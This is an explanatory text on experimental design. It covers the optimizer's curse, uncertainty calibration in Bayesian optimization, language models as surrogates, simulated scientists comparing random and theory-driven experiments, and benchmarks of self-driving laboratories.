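Even when each prediction is right on average, the highest of many predictions is usually too high. Suppose 100 candidate designs all truly yield 80%, and the model's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest prediction will average about 92.5%, but a chemist who runs that design will get about 80%. With 10 candidates the highest prediction would average 87.7%, and with 1,000 it would average 96.2%, so the gap between prediction and result grows with the number of candidates.

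James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives its size for three options whose estimation errors have the same standard deviation. If the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 when each option is better than the next by one standard deviation, and to 0.07 when the gap is three. The curse is worst when the candidates are nearly equal in value, as they tend to be late in a campaign, when the loop is comparing designs around a peak.

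The curse inflates the forecast, but the chosen design may still be the best available. If the true yields of the 100 designs vary around 80 with a standard deviation of 5, the top prediction is 97.7 on average and the design behind it yields 88.9 on average, well above the 80 expected from a random pick. The chemist can correct the forecasts by pulling each one towards the overall average, and noisier predictions need a larger correction. Here the true yields and the errors have the same spread, so the chemist should halve each prediction's distance from 80, which turns 97.7 into 88.9.

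A Gaussian process corrects for the optimizer's curse automatically, because its predictions already combine the data with the prior. If the prior, length scale and noise are right, its prediction for the chosen design is not inflated, no matter how many designs were compared. If these assumptions are wrong, the curse returns, because the search favors designs that the errors make look better than they are.

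*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how hard this is to rule out. The paper simulates an algorithm that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment, in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method fits a model to past outcomes, picks the assignments with the best predictions, and uses a model to estimate the gain. In the simulation, it reported gains of about 60%. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported the benefit of such a policy, 53 relied on a model in this way.

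Bastani and colleagues constructed cases where the false gain can be arbitrarily large despite standard safeguards. In these cases, the model is accurate and well calibrated on held-out data, the model family contains the truth, past assignments were random, and separate halves of the data are used to choose and evaluate the policy. One reason the false gain persists is that flexible models pull their estimates towards zero effect where data are sparse. This bias is small over the past data as a whole, but a new policy can concentrate its choices where the bias is large. For example, a ligand that truly yields 10% but appears in only two old runs may get a prediction closer to the average of 40%, so an optimizer searching for underrated ligands will also find overrated ones.

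A laboratory loop has an advantage over the refugee algorithm because it runs the design it picks. An inflated prediction lasts only until the result comes in, and it uses up one experiment. Claims that nobody tests can still be inflated, such as a predicted optimum reported at the end of a campaign or an estimate of the machine's gains in production. Published estimates of the gains from refugee matching ranged from 22% to 75%, and all of them came from models. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the team behind one of those estimates produced new ones that do not depend on a model.

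### Does better calibration find better designs?

*Recalibration* means adjusting a model's stated uncertainty to match its record. Deshpande and Kuleshov do it without running extra experiments:

1. Remove one result, refit the model to the rest, and note where the removed result falls in the model's prediction for it.
2. Repeat this for every result.
3. Widen or narrow the model's standard deviations so that stated and observed frequencies agree.
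4. Choose the next experiment with the adjusted model, and start again.

On the curve with two valleys, recalibration widened the intervals, and the search went straight to the deeper valley. The average lowest value found was −4.98, compared with −0.99 without recalibration. Across seven other test functions, recalibration helped on four, made little difference on two and hurt on one. Each comparison used only five runs. A simple transformation of the results did even better on the two-valley curve, reaching −6.02, so part of the benefit may have come from correcting a badly fitting model rather than from calibration.

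Foldager and colleagues tried a similar correction in a much larger set of simulated searches and found no general improvement. The corrected models were better calibrated, but several ended slightly further from the optimum. They also multiplied every standard deviation by constants from 0.01 to 100. Moderate changes hardly affected the final result, and the search got rapidly worse only once the calibration error passed about 0.08, a typical gap of 28 points. At equal calibration error, overconfident models did better than underconfident ones.

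The starting data may explain much of the disagreement. Foldager and colleagues began every search with 10 random designs, while Deshpande and Kuleshov began most of theirs with three. When Deshpande and Kuleshov varied this number on the two-valley curve, recalibration did better in 80% of runs with three or four starting points and in 40% with seven or ten. With only three points, an overconfident model can cause the search to miss an entire valley, but at least one of ten random points on a one-setting curve will probably land in it.

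The mixed results also have a mathematical cause. Doubling every standard deviation in an upper confidence bound is the same as doubling the multiplier, so a uniform correction makes the search explore more. This helps if the search was exploring too little. If it was already exploring enough, the correction wastes runs, however accurate the new intervals are. Expected improvement is more sensitive to uniform scaling. If the model halved the standard deviations of both X and Y, the upper confidence bound with a multiplier of 2 would still choose Y, with a score of 88 against 84 for X, but expected improvement would switch to X, with 2.01 against 1.15 for Y. A uniform correction also cannot fix a model whose standard deviation is right for X and wrong for Y.

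Lee, Errington and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, found that searches using worse-calibrated surrogates tended to finish closer to the best design, the opposite of what one would expect. They compared 15 surrogates on nine tasks, with 20 repeats each, in searches that combine many approximate evaluations with a few accurate ones that need more resources. Four of the surrogates were Gaussian processes, and the other eleven were neural networks trained on the approximate data and then corrected with the accurate data. The correlation between calibration error and final regret was negative on every task, ranging from −0.08 to −0.88.

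The Gaussian processes were the best calibrated, and on a smooth test function with two settings, the standard one also found the best designs. But in a search through 608 porous materials for separating xenon from krypton, it finished with a regret of 6.55, compared with 0.41 for the best neural network. The cause was its predictions, which ranked the candidates incorrectly, rather than its uncertainty estimates. When Lee and colleagues ignored its standard deviations and always chose the candidate it predicted to be best, its regret hardly changed. The ranking was probably wrong because a Gaussian process assumes the same smoothness everywhere, which is not true of these materials.

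A model can have sound intervals and choose poorly, or choose well with unsound ones, so these results do not contradict the gains from recalibration. Calibration matters most when the best choice depends on comparing a safe design with an uncertain one, as with X and Y, or when the starting data leave a large region untouched. On the porous materials, the cheap data already covered the range of designs, and one network's regret rose from 0.88 to 6.13 when it used its own standard deviations to explore. On two other chemistry tasks, all eleven networks did better with Thompson sampling, which uses the uncertainty, than with the highest prediction alone.

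These correlations do not show that poor calibration helps. Lee and colleagues measured calibration on the cheap data and regret on the expensive data, and much of the pattern may come from other differences between the two families of model they compared. Foldager and colleagues found the opposite link across kinds of model, but it has the same weakness, since it vanished within each kind. In both studies, the choice of model mattered more than the calibration of its intervals, at least when neither was terrible.

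### Intervals for designs the model picked itself

*Conformal prediction* builds intervals from past errors, and their coverage does not depend on the model being right. Suppose the chemist sets aside 19 results that the model has not seen and lists how far off each prediction was. The interval for a new design is the model's prediction plus or minus the 18th smallest of these errors. If the new design comes from the same process as the other 19, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The error is therefore among the 18 smallest, and the result falls inside the interval, with probability 18/20, or 90%.

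The guarantee fails in a loop because the loop picks the design with the highest score, so the next design does not come from the same process. In the *x*² example of the previous section, a straight line fitted to readings from the two ends of the range has errors of about 0.1. A conformal interval for the middle would be about 1 ± 0.16, but the true value there is 0.

One fix is to weight the past errors. If the loop is three times as likely to run a certain kind of design as the process behind the old data was, errors on those designs count three times as much. The new design also gets a weight, and because its error is still unknown, the method assumes it could be arbitrarily large. With 19 old results of weight 1 and a new design of weight 3, the new design has 3/22 of the total weight, or about 14%. A 90% interval can leave out only 10%, so the interval is infinite. An infinite interval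 is useless for planning, but it accurately reflects how little the old data reveal about that design.

Weighting also requires the chemist to know how likely the loop was to pick each design. A loop that always runs the highest-scoring design gives that design probability 1 and every other design 0, so the old data usually get no weight. A loop that chooses partly at random, as Thompson sampling does, makes the calculation possible, but the weights must still account for how the probabilities depend on earlier results.

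Another repair adjusts the intervals as results arrive. Let the interval be the prediction plus or minus *q* standard deviations, and update *q* after every run:

- *q* rises by 0.9 × *η* if the interval missed the result
- *q* falls by 0.1 × *η* if the interval contained it

where *η* sets the speed of adjustment. The rises and falls balance only if one interval in ten misses. Adding up the steps shows that after *T* runs

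- share of misses = 0.1 + (total change in *q*) / (*η* × *T*)

As long as *q* stays within limits, the share of misses must approach 10% whatever designs the loop picks, even if an opponent picks them to make the intervals miss. With a small budget, though, the share can still be far from 10%. With *η* = 0.5, if *q* has to grow by 2 before the intervals are wide enough, the share of misses is 30% after 20 runs and 11% after 400. And since the share is an average over all runs, the misses could all fall on the promising designs.

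*Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* also corrects the model's probabilities step by step, because the model's own actions shift the data. It reported better optima on a few test functions. Methods like these depart from Bayes' rule. Dawid proved that a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect to be miscalibrated.

Good conformal intervals may not improve the search. The version with 19 set-aside results gives every design an interval of the same width, so ranking designs by the top of the interval is the same as ranking them by prediction, and the loop stops exploring. Scaling each interval by the model's standard deviation amounts to changing the multiplier in the upper confidence bound. These methods are more useful for helping a chemist judge how far to trust a prediction than for choosing the next experiment.

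### Language models as surrogates

A language model can also act as the surrogate, predicting results that a program then uses to choose experiments. Khan and colleagues tested this on programs for graphics processors, where compiling and timing each candidate is slow. The model read the code of a reference program and a candidate and gave probabilities for eight ranges of speedup. They then ranked 480 candidates by expected speedup and measured how close the best of the top-ranked candidates came to the fastest overall, averaged over budgets from 1% to 50% of the candidates.

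| Language model | Expected calibration error | Share of the best speedup found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | 0.62 | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.48 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.44 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.40 | 80% |

All four models were badly calibrated. A model that was 90% confident and right 28% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.62. The better a model was at ranking, the worse its calibration, as in the study by Lee and colleagues. Four models are too few to support a rule, and the figures in the last column had standard deviations of up to 4 points across three repeated runs.

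Khan and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B on past measurements with three kinds of reward. A reward only for picking the right range reduced the calibration error slightly but made the search a little worse, and the model became confident in some forecasts that were far off. Adding a reward based on the *Brier score*, which penalizes the squared gap between each stated probability and what happened, cut the calibration error by 0.11 and raised by 2 points the share of the best speedup that the search found. That gain is within the variation between runs, though it appeared at most budgets. A third reward, which also scored the whole set of probabilities but gave credit for near misses, improved calibration slightly and did not help the search.

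In a full search on six tasks, the Brier-trained model screened four times as many candidates for the same number of timings. The resulting program was faster on three tasks, about as fast on one, and 5% to 7% slower on the other two.

A Gaussian process's stated uncertainty follows from the kernel and the data, but a language model's also depends on how the program asks for predictions. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave language models a few points from an unknown curve and asked for values elsewhere. They measured uncertainty from the probabilities of the words in the answer and from how much repeated answers varied, then compared it with the true ambiguity, meaning how much the curves that fit the points differ at each place. With a neutral prompt, the match was often weak, and sometimes the model was more certain where the ambiguity was greater. A one-sentence warning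 that many functions could fit the points improved the match when the program asked for one value at a time, but helped much less when it asked for all the values at once.

Unlike a Gaussian process with fixed settings, the language models also made different predictions when the same data came in a different order. The language models' confidence typically fell at first and then recovered as points came in. When the least informative points came first, confidence fell later, so the models stayed confident for longer in a curve they had hardly revised. A chemist who ran the same experiments in a different order could therefore get a different next suggestion.

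Lei and Cooper also tested whether these differences affect a search, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without written reasoning. On Branin, a test function common in optimization papers, the model did better than a Gaussian process, although the prompt described the function only as unknown. This advantage disappeared when the researchers moved the function's best points but kept its general shape. The model had probably recognized the function, and its confidence came from memory that no longer applied. The warning about ambiguity helped somewhat on the altered function. In a battery-design task, where general knowledge of electrodes was relevant, GPT-5.4 found better designs than the standard methods.

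## Simulated scientists: random against theory-driven choice

So far the chemist has used one kind of model to get numbers, but scientists also have to decide which theory is right. The usual advice is to choose experiments that test theories. Karl Popper told scientists to look for results that would refute their theories, and Imre Lakatos stressed crucial experiments, which decide between two rivals. In 2022, *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, by Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, tested this advice on simulated scientists and found that choosing experiments at random worked better. *Collective Intelligence* published the study in February 2026.

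### A world of clusters

The simulated world is a set of bell-shaped clusters in several dimensions. Dubova and colleagues suggest picturing an alien species in which each member has a height, a weight, a brain size and a memory score, and some of these go together. To run an experiment, an agent (a program standing in for a scientist) fixes one property, such as height, and the simulation draws an alien of that height and reports its other properties. The agent's theory is an *autoencoder*, a small neural network that compresses the measurements and then tries to rebuild them. It can rebuild them well only if it has captured which properties go together. The agents work in groups and can share data or theories.

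The groups differ in how their agents pick the next experiment:

- **Confirmation:** close to an earlier observation that the agent's theory explains well.
- **Falsification:** close to an earlier observation that the theory explains badly.
- **Disagreement:** close to an earlier observation on which two agents' theories differ widely.
- **Novelty:** far from everything the agent has observed.
- **Random:** anywhere.

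Two other strategies mix disagreement with confirmation or falsification. Every agent except the random ones starts with ten random observations and afterwards picks observations at random 10% of the time.

Dubova and colleagues ran 9,060 simulations, varying group size, the complexity of the world and how agents communicated. They scored each theory on the data the agents had collected, which is all a scientist can check, and on a representative sample of the whole world. The table gives the difference in error from random choice, so a negative number is an improvement.

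| Strategy | Error on the agents' own data | Error on the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |

Agents that looked for confirmation scored best on their own data but had the worst theories of the world. Dubova and colleagues call this an illusion of success. The theory-driven agents had collected a narrower set of observations, which was easier to explain.

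Among groups with the same strategy, those with a smaller error on their own data also tended to have a smaller error on the whole world, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the results well. Perceived success is misleading only in comparisons between groups that chose their experiments differently. This is a problem in practice, because people compare the track records of laboratories with different habits.

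Random choice did best, or tied for best, after 50 observations and at every later check up to 300. Starting the agents with good theories didn't reverse the result. In a reply to a blog post about the preprint, Dubova wrote that all three researchers had expected falsification and crucial experiments to do best.

### What the simulated world leaves out

The scoring favors random choice. Dubova and colleagues test each theory on a representative sample of the world, so the random agents face the least covariate shift. A scientist who cares about only a small part of the world, such as the few reactions worth running in a factory, would want a different test.

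The strategies are also crude versions of what the philosophers proposed. An agent set on falsification runs experiments near an earlier failure, without working out which untried experiments its theory is most likely to fail. An autoencoder gives no probabilities over rival theories, so no agent could calculate an expected information gain. The simulation is therefore evidence against chasing known anomalies, but much weaker evidence against Lindley's measure.

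Random choice can miss rare effects in a large space. Suppose an effect appears only when six settings each fall in the right fifth of their range. One random experiment in 15,625 would show it, and a chemist would need about 10,800 runs for an even chance of seeing it once. The simulated agents never face this problem because they fix only one property and the simulated world fills in the others, so their experiments keep producing aliens that exist in that world.

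The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, points out that drawing experiments at random requires a theory, at least an implicit one, of which experiments the space includes. A psychologist who randomizes over screen colors and font sizes has already assumed that those matter. Hullman prefers a middle course, in which researchers define the space explicitly and sample it more evenly. In one of her examples, psychologists studying overconfidence could draw questions from all pairs of large cities instead of picking trick questions such as whether Rome lies south of New York.

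A reader of the post gave a real example that favors random choice. Some economists believed that Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, predicts how people play, and others didn't. Each camp ran experiments on games that suited its view and kept finding that it was right. This led to a proposal to test the theory on randomly selected games.

Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, simulated a messier world, in which patches of regularity sit in random noise and agents specialize in parts of the space. In 2,301 simulations, theories still looked better to the agents than they were, and the gap grew with the number of dimensions. When agents copied the theories that seemed most successful, the worst theories improved and the best got worse. The study didn't compare random with theory-driven experiments, so it supports the finding that agents overrate their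 theories but not the ranking of strategies. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), Dubova thinks it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

### A second test with models of human behavior

In *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023) replaced the clusters with four established psychological models as the simulated participants. The models cover sorting objects into categories, choosing between gambles, naming the ink color of a color word (the Stroop task) and switching between tasks. The theory was a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting the probability of a choice, that included every factor and interaction.

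Each simulation began with ten evenly spaced experiments and then ran 50 rounds of ten more. The strategies were random choice, novelty and three that used the fitted model:

- **Least confident** ran the experiments where the model's prediction was closest to 50%.
- **Model comparison** ran those where the regression disagreed most with a simpler one that had no interactions.
- **Falsification** trained a neural network to predict where the regression's error would be largest, and ran experiments there.

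Musslick and colleagues repeated each combination 20 times and measured the error over every possible experiment. The table gives the change in final error relative to random choice. A dash means no statistically clear difference.

| Simulated task | Novelty | Least confident | Model comparison | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorizing objects | – | – | +39% | +25% |
| Choosing between gambles | – | – | +1% | −2% |
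| Stroop task | – | +3% | +4% | +4% |
| Switching tasks | – | – | +37% | +23% |

Active choice beat random choice in one of the 16 comparisons, lost in eight and made no clear difference in seven. The one win came from falsification, which slightly improved a regression that still predicted the gambles poorly. The regression's mean squared error was about 0.39, whereas always predicting 50% would give an error of at most 0.25.

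Musslick and colleagues blame narrow sampling, and their plots do show the model comparison and falsification strategies concentrating on small parts of the space. Their statistical evidence is weaker. They report a correlation of 0.51 between the final error and the variance of the collected results, so more varied data went with larger errors, the opposite of what their explanation predicts. The correlation probably reflects differences between tasks, since the gambles had both the most varied results and the largest error. In three of the tasks, the least-confident strategy did just as well as random choice, although its results had only about a tenth of the variance.

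None of the four simulated participants is a logistic regression, so the model is wrong in every test. An earlier section explained why a wrong model narrows the sampling. These tests leave open whether active choice works better than random choice when the theories can take the right form.

### ATLAS: theories that can take the right form

*ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) keeps several theories at once and uses the data to shape their structure. The task is a repeated choice between options that sometimes pay a reward. An experiment is a table that fixes in advance which option would pay on each trial. The participants are two simulated learners that follow known rules: Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each option's value, and a leaky actor-critic, which stores its preferences separately from its estimate of how much reward to expect.

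Each cycle has four steps:

1. Train many small neural networks on all the data so far, with a penalty that pushes each one to use few internal variables. Varying the penalty gives both simple and complicated theories.
2. Keep a few that predict held-out data well.
3. Search for the reward table on which these networks disagree most. The program starts from a random table, flips one entry at a time and keeps each flip that increases the disagreement. It does this from 128 starting tables.
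4. Run the best table on the learner and add the result to the data.

Disagreement measures how much more probable a network's simulated behavior is under that network than under another, averaged over pairs of networks. Tests A and B of the old catalyst compare two theories using a yes-or-no result. Their disagreement scores are 0.63 bits for A and 1.20 for B, while their true information gains are 0.147 and 0.278. Both measures rank B above A, but the score isn't an information gain, since a yes-or-no result can't yield more than 1 bit. The score can also rank tests wrongly because it favors extreme predictions. A test that came out positive 20% of the time in one state and 0.01% in the other would score 1.13 bits, well above A, although its true gain is only 0.107 bits.

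The resulting experiments don't look like ones a psychologist would design. To tell apart two Q-learners with different learning speeds, the program built blocks in which first one option gave rewards, then both, then the other. It also withheld a reward on the same trial in all ten runs of the search.

Éltető and colleagues compared eight runs of 100 cycles on each learner with ten runs of random reward tables. They also tried a handmade recipe from published animal research, in which the chance of reward for each option drifts up and down over time. After 100 designed experiments, the networks had the correct internal structure in all eight runs for both learners. Random tables needed 1,000 experiments to do as well. The handmade recipe also needed 1,000 for Q-learning and never did as well for the actor-critic. On other measures, the advantage over random choice was fivefold to tenfold.

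These conditions are close to ideal for active choice. Earlier work had used both learners to test this type of network, so the right theory was available from the start. The participants never got bored or changed their strategy. The handmade recipe fairly represents laboratory practice, but it was fixed in advance, and an expert might have adapted it after seeing the results.

### AutoCog: language models that argue

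In AutoCog, language models write the theories as well as the experiments. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a task in which people use several experts' ratings to choose the better of two products, knowing each expert's stated accuracy. Psychologists have several theories of how people do this. In *take-the-best*, people follow the most accurate expert who rates the products differently. In *tallying*, they count every expert equally. In the *weighted-additive* rule, they weight each rating in proportion to the expert's accuracy.

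The system starts with two theories written as computer programs. For each theory, an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro proposes an experiment on which that theory should do better than the other, and a statistic that would show this. Before recruiting anyone, the system simulates both theories and checks that the statistic would separate them with 25 participants. After the experiment, another agent compares the predictions with the results, and the system rewrites the weaker theory.

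Jagadish and colleagues used simulated participants to test the value of the designed experiments, replacing them with random ones and leaving the rest of the system almost unchanged. Each version had three attempts at each hidden rule. Both versions found take-the-best every time. With designed experiments, the system also found a contrarian rule called take-the-worst in two of three attempts, and perseveration, where the participant repeats earlier choices whatever the ratings, in all three. With random experiments, it never found either of these two rules.

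That looks like a clear benefit of design, at least for the strange rules that a language model wouldn't guess. But when Jagadish and colleagues told the agents to be neutral instead of arguing for a theory, the system found perseveration in none of three attempts, even though the experiments separated the theories just as well. Replacing the agents' statistics with a fixed formula had the same effect. Good experiments may therefore have been necessary but not sufficient, and three attempts per condition are too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

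The system then carried out ten online studies in one run, with 250 human participants in total. The typical gap between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a product fell from about 30 percentage points after the first cycle to about 10 after the fifth. On an older published experiment, the final theory was off by about 19 points, compared with 23 for the best standard theory.

A second run used ratings on a longer scale and produced a theory with diminishing returns, in which a step from 0 to 1 counts for more than a step from 4 to 5. Jagadish and colleagues registered three predictions in advance and tested them on 150 new people. Participants' choices favored the new theory over each of the standard ones. When one product was a point better low on the scale and the other was a point better high on it, they picked the first 58% of the time. The third prediction, that a pattern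 of ratings would have less effect higher up the scale, held only weakly (74.5% against 77.4%). None of the studies with people included a random arm.

### Auto-Psych: greedy information gain with real participants

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, the system closest to the method of the earlier sections. Auto-Psych keeps a list of theories, treats them as equally likely, and greedily picks a set of questions by their expected information gain about which theory is right. It then posts the experiment online, and language-model agents criticize the best theory and write new ones.

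Prystawski and colleagues tried three tasks. In the first, 359 people judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. In the second, 1,659 people guessed which picture a speaker meant by a single word. The third, in which people generalize from a few example numbers, was a replay benchmark, meaning that the system chose which answers to reveal from a published set of 272,700.

In all three tasks the system found theories that predicted people better than the ones it started with. In simulated tests it also came close to rules that Prystawski and colleagues had hidden, including some deliberately inhuman ones. Its choices were somewhat narrow, and in the coin task 453 of the 576 chosen displays used the longest sequences allowed. This doesn't seem to have ruined the theories, at least in the number task, where the best new theory also did best on the questions that no run had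 picked.

The useful comparison with random choice came in a preregistered follow-up to the word task, with 1,108 people, in which Prystawski and colleagues picked half of the displays by information gain and half at random. The table shows how much each run's best theory improved log predictive probability over the best theory that the runs had started from, with the standard error.

| Best theory from | Displays chosen by information gain | Random displays |
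|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | +142 ± 27 | +56 ± 22 |
| Run 2 | +27 ± 21 | −18 ± 11 |
| Run 3 | +29 ± 20 | +32 ± 12 |

Run 1's theory won by much more on the chosen displays than on the random ones. The chosen displays were picked because the theories differ on them, so the margin there overstates how much better the theory predicts an ordinary display. Run 2's theory came out ahead on the chosen displays and behind on the random ones, though both differences are small enough to be chance. A chemist who tests a theory only on experiments picked to separate it from its rivals learns which theory does better on those experiments, but needs some random experiments to learn how well the theory does in general.

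The follow-up doesn't show whether random experiments would have produced better theories, because all three runs built their theories from chosen experiments. Prystawski and colleagues cite Dubova and colleagues and leave the question open.

### Known truths and real people

Only a simulation can settle some of these questions. Éltető and colleagues can report eight successes out of eight because they wrote the rule that the learner follows. With people, nobody can confirm that a theory is correct, and a researcher can only say that it predicts new data better than its rivals. Detecting the illusion of success requires a known truth, because the agents' own scores are misleading. A simulation also lets researchers change one thing, such as how an agent picks experiments, and repeat the whole history of a science thousands of times.

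The drawback of simulation is that the researchers decide what there is to find. Whether active choice beats random choice depends heavily on whether the theories can match the truth, and the researchers decide that too. Musslick and colleagues simulated participants that their regression model could not match, while the simulated learners in ATLAS suited its networks. Real people could fall anywhere between these cases, and they are also noisier. When Jagadish and colleagues made simulated participants answer at random on three quarters of trials, the recovered theories looked much less like the true one. Simulated participants also could not have shown that people discount high ratings, because no one had programmed them to do so.

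A direct test on people would run the same software twice with the same number of participants, once with experiments it chooses and once with random ones, and compare the two final theories on new, randomly drawn questions. Auto-Psych already has all the parts needed for this test, but none of the three systems has been tested this way.

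## Machine choice against random sampling and other algorithms

Chemists and materials scientists have often run the same search twice, once with a machine choosing the experiments and once without, a comparison that the psychology software still lacks. Most of these comparisons concern Bayesian optimization, so they measure how quickly each search finds a good result.

### Acceleration and enhancement

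Suppose the chemist runs one campaign with an optimizer and a reference campaign with experiments chosen at random, and records the best yield so far after every run. Each campaign first reaches the yields below at the runs shown.

| Runs | Machine's best yield (%) | Random campaign's best yield (%) | Enhancement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 45 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 70 | 50 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 78 | 60 | 1.30 |
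| 40 | 79 | 70 | 1.13 |
| 160 | 80 | 78 | 1.03 |

The *enhancement factor* is the machine's best yield divided by the reference campaign's after the same number of runs. After 10 runs it is 70/50 = 1.4. The *acceleration factor* is the number of runs the reference campaign needs to reach a target, divided by the number the machine needs. For a target of 70% it is 40/10 = 4.

The acceleration factor depends on the target. Here it is 2 for a target of 50% (10 runs against 5) and 8 for a target of 78% (160 against 20), so "four times faster" means little without the target. The enhancement factor rises, then falls back towards 1 as the random campaign catches up.

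The enhancement factor also depends on where the measurement scale places zero. If the machine finds a material that melts at 200 °C and the random campaign finds one that melts at 100 °C, the factor is 2. In kelvin, the factor for the same result is 473/373, or 1.27. The acceleration factor is the same on both scales.

Papers do not always define these terms the same way. *Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning* (Rohr, Stein and colleagues, 2020) uses ratios, but applies the enhancement factor to measures such as the share of the best materials found so far. *Agents for sequential learning using multiple-fidelity data* defines both factors as differences, so 10 runs against 40 would count as a gap of 30.

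### The published figures

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) found 111 papers on self-driving laboratories for their review, *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, but only about 40% had measured the machine's advantage. The review covers 42 studies with 63 benchmarks. The acceleration factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tend to be larger when there are more settings to adjust.

Adesiji and colleagues conclude that these laboratories reach top results six times faster than random sampling on average. But only 19 of the 33 acceleration factors they list compare a machine with random sampling, and grouping the 33 in different ways gives quite different medians.

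| Comparisons | Number | Median acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33 | 6 |
| Against random sampling | 19 | 5 |
| Against a grid or evenly spread designs | 6 | 35 |
| Against other algorithms or people | 8 | 3.5 |
| One to three settings | 7 | 2.5 |
| Four settings | 13 | 10 |
| Five to ten settings | 13 | 7.4 |

Machine choice shows its largest advantage over grids and evenly spread designs. *Building a “Hello World” for self-driving labs* (Baird and Sparks, 2023) found that, in a teaching demonstration that mixes colored light, Bayesian optimization was typically the most efficient method, followed by random search and then grid search.

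When the reference is a grid search, the factor can also fall as the target gets stricter. *Accelerating the design of lattice structures using machine learning* reports that an optimizer needed 81% fewer simulations than a grid search to reach 90% of a performance scale, and 65% fewer to reach 95%, which are factors of about 5 and 3. The factor fell because the optimizer's count rose from 50 to 94 simulations while the grid's stayed at about 265, the size that both percentages imply. Against random sampling, a stricter target usually raises the factor, because the random campaign has to continue until it reaches the target.

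The success of random sampling depends only on how rare good designs are. After *n* random runs, the chance of having hit the top fraction *q* of designs at least once is

- 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Random sampling needs 69 runs for an even chance of finding a design in the top 1%, whether there are two settings or twenty. It needs about 6,900 if only one design in 10,000 meets the target. A researcher can therefore get a large acceleration factor by setting a demanding target. The review's highest factor, 100, comes from a simulated search for better palladium films, run on a model fitted to laboratory data. The optimizer needed 100 steps to match 10,000 random samples.

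The same formula suggests why the factor might grow with the number of settings. If a good yield requires every setting to lie in the right fifth of its range, one random design in 25 is good with two settings and one in 625 with four. The published factors rise unevenly. Their median is lower for tasks with five or more settings than for tasks with four, and the factors for four-setting tasks alone range from 1.4 to 100. The number of settings is therefore a poor predictor of the factor a particular laboratory can expect.

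The enhancement factor over random sampling peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per setting. With four settings, the peak comes at 40 to 80 runs, so a chemist with a budget of 20 would stop well before the machine's advantage was largest. The peak is not a guide to when to stop, since the machine may still be improving while random sampling catches up.

The height of the peak varied widely, mainly because some studies compared the best property value and others counted how many good designs each campaign had found. Comparing best values gave peaks between 1 and 2, while counting good designs gave peaks of up to 23. With the first measure, the factor cannot exceed the best possible yield divided by the median, because one random run typically gives the median yield. If the best yield is 80% and the median is 40%, no algorithm can score above 2.

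Adesiji and colleagues tested this by simulating searches for a single peak over two settings, with 100 campaigns for each version. Raising the peak relative to the median increased the enhancement factor but did not change the acceleration factor. Narrowing the peak increased the number of runs the optimizer needed.

Failures are probably missing from the record. None of the 33 factors in the review is below 1. Rohr and colleagues reported that some of their models were much slower than random choice, but the review lists only their factors of 5 and 10. Laboratories have little reason to publish a comparison in which their optimizer did worse, and most of the 111 papers contain no comparison. If ten more comparisons showed no gain, including them would lower the median factor from 6 to 4.

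### Physical campaigns

The most convincing test runs both the machine-guided campaign and the reference campaign on real samples. *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design* (Gongora et al., 2020) describes a system that 3D-prints small structures called crossed barrels and measures their toughness. The reference was a grid of 600 designs, each printed and tested three times, for a total of 1,800 tests. The paper reports that the optimizer reduced the number of experiments by a factor of almost 60.

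Adesiji and colleagues list two acceleration factors for this work: 18 when the target is the best grid result, and 56 when it is the best result the optimizer found in a limited time. These match 1,800 tests divided by 100 and by 32. A grid with one test per design would have needed only 600 tests, which would cut both factors to a third, but its readings would have been noisier. The gain in toughness was modest (an enhancement factor of 1.2).

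Counting only the machine's own runs can also mislead. In a search for brighter quantum dots, researchers ran 150 evenly spread experiments, and the best scored 151. An optimizer then reached 158 in four runs, and the review gives an acceleration factor of 37.5, which is 150 divided by 4. But the optimizer had learned from those 150 experiments, so the whole search took 154. Beating the previous 150 in four runs is still impressive, but the factor leaves the earlier experiments out of the optimizer's total.

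Physical tests can give smaller figures than simulations of the same problem. One group working on perovskite solar cells compared Bayesian optimization with evenly spread experiments. In a simulation using a model fitted to the group's data, the acceleration factor was 61. In the laboratory, where each method had 85 sets of conditions, the optimizer found four times as many good films. The two figures measure different things, but only the laboratory figure reflects everything that can vary in a real experiment.

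*Post-ageing guided closed-loop discovery of multi-element alloy catalysts for automotive exhaust purification* compared how often alloys picked by a model and alloys picked at random outperformed palladium. On three performance measures, the model's picks succeeded 27%, 44% and 37% of the time, and random picks 1.3%, 3.1% and 1.5%. The paper describes this as a 20- to 30-fold gain, but the ratios are 21, 14 and 25, all far too large to be due to chance.

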